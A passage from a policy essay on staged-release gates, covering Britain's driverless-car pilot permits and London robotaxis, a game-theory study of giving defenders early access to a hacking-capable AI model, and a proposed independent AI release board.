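The entry requirements for driverless pilots are demanding. The cars must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". Officials audit the company, assess its safety case and run their own spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The order that allows the cars on the road identifies each vehicle, so a company would presumably need official agreement to add more. The company must also report collisions within 24 hours.

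The first permits will last 12 to 18 months. In the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026), 63 per cent of those who answered the question supported shorter initial permits. One person warned that long permits "risk entrenching flawed systems before their real-world impacts are fully understood". A private-hire operator preferred licences with no end date, as in the water and energy industries. Another operator thought five years was a reasonable time to recover its investment.

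But the expiry date is weaker than it looks, because a company that applies for renewal on time keeps its permit until officials decide, up to a maximum of five years from the start. A slow decision could therefore extend an 18-month permit by another three and a half years. The government wanted to protect passengers and staff from administrative delays, and it can still suspend or withdraw a permit in the meantime. But this puts the burden of proof back on officials, which an expiry date should avoid. One respondent from the self-driving industry suggested a better rule, which would allow a three-month extension only when the authority had caused the delay.

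The renewal period also opens early, six months before a permit expires, and closes two months before expiry. A company with a 12-month permit therefore has to apply between the sixth and tenth months, when much of the evidence is still missing.

Two authorities can refuse a permit for a taxi-like service in London. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency grants permits on behalf of the transport secretary, but only if Transport for London (TfL) consents. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide but has given no date, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The assembly's transport committee wants TfL to issue the permits itself. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's more complex streets, which is a good reason for a local pilot.

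Officials can withdraw a permit if the cars repeatedly break traffic rules or cause an "unacceptable delay" to emergency workers. They can also act if the company fails to meet an expectation it stated in its application. This could be very useful for holding a company to its own predictions, such as how often its cars would need remote help. In urgent cases, officials can suspend the permit first and hear the company's arguments afterwards.

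However, none of these grounds has a numerical threshold. Britain has good rules for starting a pilot and a date for reviewing it, but the published rules don't specify any pilot result that would block renewal or expansion.

The timing is also poor. By 4 September 2026, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A 12-month permit granted in January 2027 would expire in January 2028, after the full rules are due. The government wants the pilots to inform those rules. Early reports may do so, but complete results would arrive too late, as they did for Britain's New Deal for Lone Parents.

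Uber and Wayve have carried paying passengers in London since 3 September under ordinary private-hire rules, with a licensed driver in every car. Like Tesla in California, they can build a customer base before running cars without drivers.

### A head start for defenders

For AI models with strong hacking abilities, the order of access may matter as much as the size of the first group. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release as a game with three players. An AI company chooses how many weeks defenders get a new model before anyone else. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws.

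The attacker needs to find a flaw and build a working exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to work out what it repairs. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success, which depends on the AI model that side uses.

Landolt and colleagues couldn't measure those chances directly. They asked a panel of five AI personas, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, to estimate them from test results. For Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates imply these average times for a single flaw:

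| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch | Attacker builds an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Everybody | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

Releasing the AI model to everyone at once speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it helps attackers more. Only releasing it to defenders first lets them patch flaws before attackers exploit them. With two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, which lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under an immediate public release to 0.27, on the study's scale. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates at random, giving defenders the model first was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on which pair of AI models they compared.

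The general result is more convincing than the 24-week figure. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was about 12 weeks, and the calculations covered at most three flaws, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what a delay costs the company, so they chose a plausible value for it. They assumed that defenders can see how far the attacker has got, that no rival releases a similar model, and in effect that none of the early users leaks access. If a rival released one after four weeks, most of the head start would disappear.

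Anthropic waited nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5 to the public. That was shorter than either estimate, but Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, which the game doesn't include.

In the game, the company also sets the head start in advance, so nothing the defenders discover can lengthen it. To make the results binding, the company could promise to continue the preview until defenders had repaired, say, 90 per cent of the serious flaws they had found. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release, so a company can count repairs. Under this rule, however, one slow software maker could hold up the release for everyone.

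### A release board for AI

Landolt and colleagues point out that a company weighs the benefit to defenders against its own cost of delay, so it may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) raise a related concern about Europe's AI Act in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They argue that a company's engineers or managers shouldn't decide alone whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is partly a moral judgement. In older industries, a safety team can often look up an agreed threshold in a technical standard, but there is no such threshold yet for the most advanced AI models.

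An independent staged-release board could take over that decision. Before a preview, the company and the board would agree on what the preview had to show. Outside testers would report directly to the board, and the model would reach the next group of users only if the board approved. With GPT-5.6, for example, the board could have published how well the safeguards had to perform before the 20-organisation preview could end.

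The board would need legal power, since Microsoft tested its chatbot in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. It would also need members who understand the models but don't own shares in the companies, and there may not be many such people. Someone would also have to decide what happens if the board misses its deadline. Letting the release go ahead could reward a company for swamping the board with paperwork, but delaying it could let an understaffed board hold up a useful model for months.

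A board that controlled only public releases would also miss models that a company uses only internally. To cover them, it would need to review internal deployment as a separate stage.

### Would strict gates cost lives?

If a new system is safer than what it replaces, each month of testing leaves people exposed to harm that the new system would have prevented. Drug development shows how slow a strict process can become. IQVIA found that it took as long from start to finish in 2025 as in any other year of the past decade. Chien quotes an American appeals court's view that sometimes "a month of experience will be worth a year of hearings". BusinessLDN (2026), a London business group, wants a "clear, proportionate and predictable route to market" for self-driving cars.

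Gates can also protect existing businesses. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, has raised the possibility of a cap on robotaxis, partly out of concern for the livelihoods of taxi and private-hire drivers, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). A high mileage requirement could similarly favour Waymo over a newcomer with less money.

The best reply is that a well-designed gate would mostly delay systems that prevent few crashes or none, and would barely delay those that would save the most lives. Suppose the fleet in the one-year, 50-car pilot can grow only if it has four crashes or fewer, when human drivers would average five. A system with 80 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers would pass more than 99 per cent of the time. A system with 20 per cent fewer would pass 63 per cent of the time, and one that was only as safe as human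 drivers would pass 44 per cent of the time.

The year still delays expansion, so a company with strong evidence from similar cities should be able to start with a larger fleet. The rule should also bind officials. If the company meets the criterion, the next increase should follow by a set date unless officials publish evidence of a specific new danger. A newcomer could then show investors exactly what it had to achieve, which it can't do now in California or Britain.

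London could still limit robotaxis to protect drivers' incomes or reduce congestion. But it should make that decision separately and give its reasons, because officials who imposed a cap to protect jobs would not lift it, however good the safety record was.
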